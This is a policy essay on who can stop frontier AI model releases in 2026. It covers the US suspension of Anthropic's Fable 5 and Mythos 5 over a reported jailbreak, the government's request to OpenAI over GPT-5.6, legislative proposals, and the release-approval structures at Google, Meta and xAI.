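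Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because in Anthropic's tests weaker models could do the same work. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in June, they could have argued about a score instead of whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously. But the scale would also give companies that own shares in Anthropic and sell rival models a say in which flaws in Anthropic's models count as serious.

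### Influence without a vote

Amazon's shares carried no vote, and Anthropic's release procedure did not require its consent. But Amazon had people who could test a model properly, and they needed no special access because Fable 5 was on public sale. Other skilled researchers could presumably have found the same flaw, but few could have had their chief executive raise it with the Treasury Secretary within three days of the launch.

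Amazon's commercial powers were weaker than its access to officials. If it had stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, customers could still have bought the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, whereas the government's order stopped sales through every provider at once.

However, Amazon could not control the result. An investor with a contractual veto can withdraw its objection once the developer fixes the problem, but only the government could lift the export controls. Reporting a narrow flaw to officials can also lead to a broad response. The order took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence and stopped Amazon's cloud business from selling either model.

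Axios asked why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it had invested so much. Amazon stood to lose cloud fees and perhaps some of the value of its shares. But it runs software for many customers and would have to deal with attacks on that software. It also builds its own models and sells other developers' models through its Bedrock service. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Bedrock was one way to get access to the early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month. None of this establishes a commercial motive, but outsiders cannot easily rule one out.

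It would have been safer to have someone without those interests check the report before the order went out. The Commerce Department already had suitable experts at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Anthropic says researchers there later tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If they had examined Amazon's technique that Friday, the department might have asked for a new classifier without shutting down both models.

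### The request to OpenAI

Within two weeks of the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and calls it the first of its kind. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* quotes Sam Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

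| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it used | An export control order | A request |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved partners |
| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days | About two weeks |
| What the company changed | A new classifier, and promises on testing | "Many changes", in Altman's words |

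OpenAI announced the limited version on 26 June and said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called their technical abilities "impressive".

The request seems to have worked better than the order. OpenAI had not yet sold the model to anyone, so no hospital or business lost a tool it relied on, and the two sides could discuss changes before the launch. But the government had just shut down the best model of OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI had good reason to expect a similar order if it refused. A person familiar with the Fable 5 case told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House," and called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

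Officials described their authority inconsistently. In June, one official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Yet when the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied giving OpenAI any approval, saying it needed none. The restrictions also divided the president's allies. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

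### Which governments can block a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if a full year's revenue matched its third-quarter rate. The power covers only the EU market, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

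The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration can try another export order, but a court might find that export law doesn't cover the use of a hosted model. Even a valid order would not stop a company from serving Americans if the company could identify them. An executive order of 2 June calls for standards on releasing advanced models, and OpenAI complained that month that it had to operate before the standards were final.

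California can fine developers under SB 53, its frontier AI law, but the law gives the state no express power to stop a model. The state's attorney general can also enforce the agreement that protects OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but that agreement covers only OpenAI and leaves each release decision to the committee.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and gives the government no new legal powers. A company that broke it might anger the president but would not face a court order for doing so. After the Fable 5 suspension, companies may take a president's anger seriously.

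The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, concluded from the Fable 5 case that federal legislation was urgently needed, whether or not the order had been wise.

### Anthropic's proposals for court orders

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October it made two proposals under which a judge would make that decision.

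Anthropic sent a proposal to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan in which independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Developers would pay for the evaluators through a state-run fund. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom and supported evaluators inside companies, but did not support court orders to block models.

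The second was a draft federal bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out the steps:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent danger and reports it within 72 hours.
2. The department decides whether to seek a suspension.
3. A federal judge in Washington decides whether to grant it.

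The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency or official could halt a model.

Amazon's finding would almost certainly have fallen short of that threshold. If a court treated an export licence requirement as a suspension, the bill would also have prevented Lutnick from acting by letter. Anthropic was in effect proposing a rule under which Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. The evidence against Fable 5 was weak, so this doesn't make it a bad rule, but the threshold might be too high for a more serious case. For example, an evaluator may know that a model can break into hospital networks but be unable to show that an attack is imminent.

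Critics accuse Anthropic of writing rules that favour established companies. Sacks has long accused it of spreading fear about AI to achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit itself. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. The requirements for evaluations, safety frameworks and published reports are the most likely to help incumbents. A company worth over $1 trillion can easily afford them, while a new developer might have to take the money from its research budget. The blocking power probably helps incumbents less, because the largest developers are the most likely to build a model dangerous enough to trigger it.

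In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's draft bill protects the company from the government. He compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill with stronger emergency powers to shut models down. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees that Anthropic's bill is weaker, but sees a reason for this, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse an emergency power. Anthropic had cause to worry about such abuse, since earlier in 2026 the administration had designated it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the Fable 5 order.

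The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, some of which Anthropic was asking California to strengthen that same month. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

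## Google, Meta and xAI: where the owner also decides on release

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some authority over releases to people outside management. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have done so. In all three, one or two founders also hold most of the shareholders' votes, so the other investors could not force a delay even if they all wanted one.

| Developer | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | Position |
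|---|---|---|---|
| Google, owned by Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 53% together | Directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 61% | Chief executive and chairman |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% before SpaceX's listing | Chief executive, technical chief and chairman |

### Votes that other shareholders cannot match

The founders keep control through shares with extra votes. At Alphabet, these shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet (2026) nominated Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as directors in the notice of its June 2026 annual meeting. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other, or of some other shareholders, to win a contested vote. All ten shareholder proposals at that meeting failed.

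Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, is a request to Meta's board to end the arrangement that gives him more than 61% of the votes. A 2026 proposal on the same subject failed with 26.5% of the votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of the votes and opposed it, about 68% of the other votes were in favour.

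Musk's position is even stronger. SpaceX acquired xAI before filing for its stock market listing, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that he holds 85.1% of the votes. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus, he elects a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes in Class B shares. Stacker reports that he holds 93.6% of that class. Selling ordinary shares to the public therefore does not weaken his control of the board. At Anthropic, the trust holds the shares with the equivalent power.

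Directors at all three companies could still vote to delay a model, since their job is to oversee management, but at Meta and SpaceX they would be voting against a controlling shareholder who can replace them.

### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, assesses each new frontier model before its first release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

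If a model reaches one of these levels, staff add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk. On paper, this is a right of consent. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the right also covers high-risk uses inside the company.

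Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't name the governance function. Its one-paragraph section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific. It identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases", which makes the forum the likeliest holder of the right of consent. Google has at least three other councils, none of which is known to vote on releases:

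- The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists its chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility.
- The AGI Safety Council is led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory.
- The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. It makes recommendations to the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities.

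Only the last of these is described as including Alphabet directors, and it makes recommendations rather than decisions. The directors could presumably use it to ask about an upcoming release, but its stated subjects are broad, such as sharing the benefits of AI and agreeing on international standards.

It is unclear who sits on the Launch Review forum, or whether one member's objection is enough to stop a launch. Its members probably answer to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He reports directly to Pichai and is responsible for building Gemini 4, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. If the forum's members do answer to him, the people who approve a model and the people who build it have the same boss.

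The framework also gives reviewers considerable discretion. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. A new version of an existing model needs another assessment only if it has become capable enough to undermine the earlier case for release. The rule is sensible for minor updates, but someone at Google has to decide which updates are minor, much as someone at OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

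Reviewers may also consider a model's marginal risk by comparing it with what rivals already offer. Google treats this as one factor among several and, unlike Anthropic, requires no extra approval when it plays a major role in the decision.

Google has sometimes made outsiders wait for its safety evidence. Fortune reported that in 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing documentation of its safety tests, apparently breaking promises to governments. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and later published a six-page summary, which one AI governance expert found "meager". The delay doesn't prove that Google had skipped the tests. When it launched Gemini 3, Google published a report explaining why it considered the model safe, and it gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access.

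### Two weeks of restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, on 30 September 2026, but at first gave it mainly to vetted cybersecurity specialists through its Fairwind Program. It also took part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google planned to use testers' feedback to improve the safeguards and gave no date for wider access.

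The wider release came two weeks later, in mid-October. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers got Argon, but users of the free Gemini service did not, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview restricted for about two months.

Two weeks may have been enough, since Google had presumably tested Argon for some time before the announcement, and the early users could report flaws while few people could exploit them. In one early test, the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. But Google had set no public condition for ending the restriction, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company simply felt ready to sell.

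Google had commercial reasons to hurry. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes months of delays and Google's efforts to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Google dropped it in September. CNA gives no safety reason for the decision, so the cancellation is not evidence that the Launch Review forum blocked anything.

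The public version refuses requests that could help with a cyberattack, while Fairwind partners get a version without those guardrails. Google opened the programme to hundreds more partners at the general release. A leak from one of them could do more harm than a leak from an ordinary customer's account, so the forum would need to review that expansion as carefully as the public launch, but nobody outside Google knows whether it did.

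### Why Zuckerberg delayed Muse

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had already delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. Meta may have delayed both, since an agent needs a model to run on.

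ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post, which contrasted Meta with companies that wanted everyone to slow down together: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He has a point, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend partly on what its competitors do, whereas Meta says it waited without asking for anything in return.

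The post doesn't identify who first asked for the delay, which tests had gone badly or what changed before Meta was satisfied. Meta has a safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of developers' documents, finds that Meta's documents for Muse Spark explain the route to release much more explicitly than OpenAI's did for GPT-4. A reviewer following that route may have raised concerns about Muse. But any such reviewer inside Meta works for Zuckerberg, who could accept or reject the advice.

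Zuckerberg argues that companies have good reasons to be careful anyway. People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm may have to pay for it. These incentives are real but cover only some of the danger. An agent that helps a criminal break into a bank, for example, is doing what its user asked. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the worst accidents, because a company's losses are capped, as its investors' are.

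He also recommends outside evaluators, and says Meta already uses them "in several areas". They might discover a danger that Meta's staff missed. But as long as Meta chooses the areas and decides what to do with the findings, the evaluators can only advise.

### Musk's control and the argument over Grok 4

SpaceX now owns xAI and its Grok models, and Fortune (2026) describes Musk's control of SpaceX as complete. Like Anthropic, SpaceX intends to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies. xAI is not publicly known to have a safety body that could block a release.

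xAI does test its models and publish results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers two main dangers, malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. This gives outsiders something to check. A model card describes a product, however, and is a poor substitute for a named person or committee with the duty to refuse.

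xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for that. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Both sides could be right, since the complaint was mainly about what xAI had published. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked as last updated on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

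The critics worked for competitors, so they had an interest in making xAI look careless. But they could not see the tests, and customers were already using the model. With an independent committee, xAI could at least have named someone outside Musk's staff who had read the results before the launch.

Stacker attributes SpaceX's net loss partly to a $6.4 billion operating loss in its AI business. Musk can ignore shareholders who want that loss to shrink quickly, which helps if he wants to hold a model back. But a delay would also cost him more money than it would cost anyone else.

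### When the owner wants to go ahead

A controlling owner who also runs the company can stop a launch alone. Zuckerberg could delay Muse for months without persuading investors, and no group of shareholders could dismiss him for it. OpenAI's directors were not protected in this way in November 2023, when investors and staff got the decision to fire Sam Altman reversed within days. In September 2026 Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to Infobae, and he would not need anyone's permission to slow down Grok.

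But owners can stop a dangerous release only if they hear about the danger. An engineer at Meta who finds a serious flaw a week before launch may have to get the news past several managers whose bonuses or reputations depend on launching on time. A committee with its own right to see the test results would give that engineer another way to report the flaw.

A release is harder to stop when the owner has heard the warning and disagrees. Suppose Meta's safety staff report that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and Zuckerberg thinks they are exaggerating. The staff can argue, resign or go to the press. The directors can vote to hold the model back, but Zuckerberg can use his votes to replace them, so nobody else inside the company can block the release permanently.

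Google differs slightly because Pichai runs the company without controlling its votes. If he insisted on a launch, Page and Brin could have the board overrule him. But they would have to agree with each other and care enough to intervene in a product decision, and both would lose money from a long delay. If they wanted the launch too, the other shareholders could not stop it.

Staff could in principle resist together, as OpenAI's did, but Google has shown that it can lose senior people and carry on. Both technical co-leads of Gemini left on the day Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge. Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's previous head, presented the changes to staff in messages published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The co-leads did not leave in protest over safety, and Google announced Argon within two months. A walkout would have to be much bigger to stop a launch.

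Governments can still intervene, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5. An owner can also give up some power in advance. Meta has done this once, but for decisions about posts, not models.

### Could an oversight board judge a model?

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019, after several crises over what it allowed on its social networks. The Board reviews individual content decisions, and Meta must follow its rulings, for example by restoring a post it took down. The Board also makes broader recommendations about Meta's rules, but Meta may reject them.

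Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026, according to its members Yoshino and Lemos. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part, though the people counting have an interest in the Board's success, and a partial adoption can be small. Even so, the Board shows that a company with a controlling owner can accept binding decisions from outsiders for years.

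Yoshino and Lemos set three conditions for effective oversight of an AI company:

1. The overseers must be independent of the company and come from a range of countries and cultures. They would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause.
2. They must apply standards that the company cannot change when it finds them inconvenient. These could be the company's own earlier commitments or an outside source, such as international human rights law.
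3. They must publish their decisions and reasons, and the company must respond in public.

Google's Launch Review forum meets none of these conditions, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to meeting the first but falls well short of the third.

The number of cases would be manageable. The Oversight Board has averaged about 30 decisions a year, while Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated between January and early November 2026. Many were for small or specialised models, which a board could deal with quickly or leave to Google.

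But judging a model before release would be much harder than judging a post, which everyone can read and which mainly needs checking against the rules. Evidence of a model's dangers depends on what testers manage to make it do, so the overseers would need their own specialists and full access to the tests. Publishing their reasons could also be dangerous, because attackers might use an account of how a safeguard failed to get round it. The overseers could publish the decision at once and withhold the technical details until the company had fixed the flaw.

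The second condition would be the hardest to meet. Human rights law helps in deciding whether a government critic's post should stay up, but it doesn't specify how many harmful requests a classifier must block. The overseers would probably have to use the company's own safety framework, and Google's depends on words such as "acceptable" and "proportionate". A company could win almost any argument about what those words mean. Before anyone could enforce the framework, Google would have to replace some of those words with test results that a model must achieve.

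An owner may also be less willing to accept a decision about a model than one about a post. Restoring a post barely affects Meta's business, but going three months without a flagship model could lose it customers. Zuckerberg would have to make the overseers' authority hard to revoke, for instance through a contract that an independent trust could enforce in court. Otherwise he could cancel the arrangement the first time they refused a release.

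A more modest version would follow the Oversight Board's example and review decisions after a company had made them. It could have examined whether Google was right to open Argon to paying users after two weeks, and its ruling would have set a standard for the next model. It could also order Google to restrict access again to a model that runs on Google's own servers, but that would not work for a model whose weights Meta had already published.
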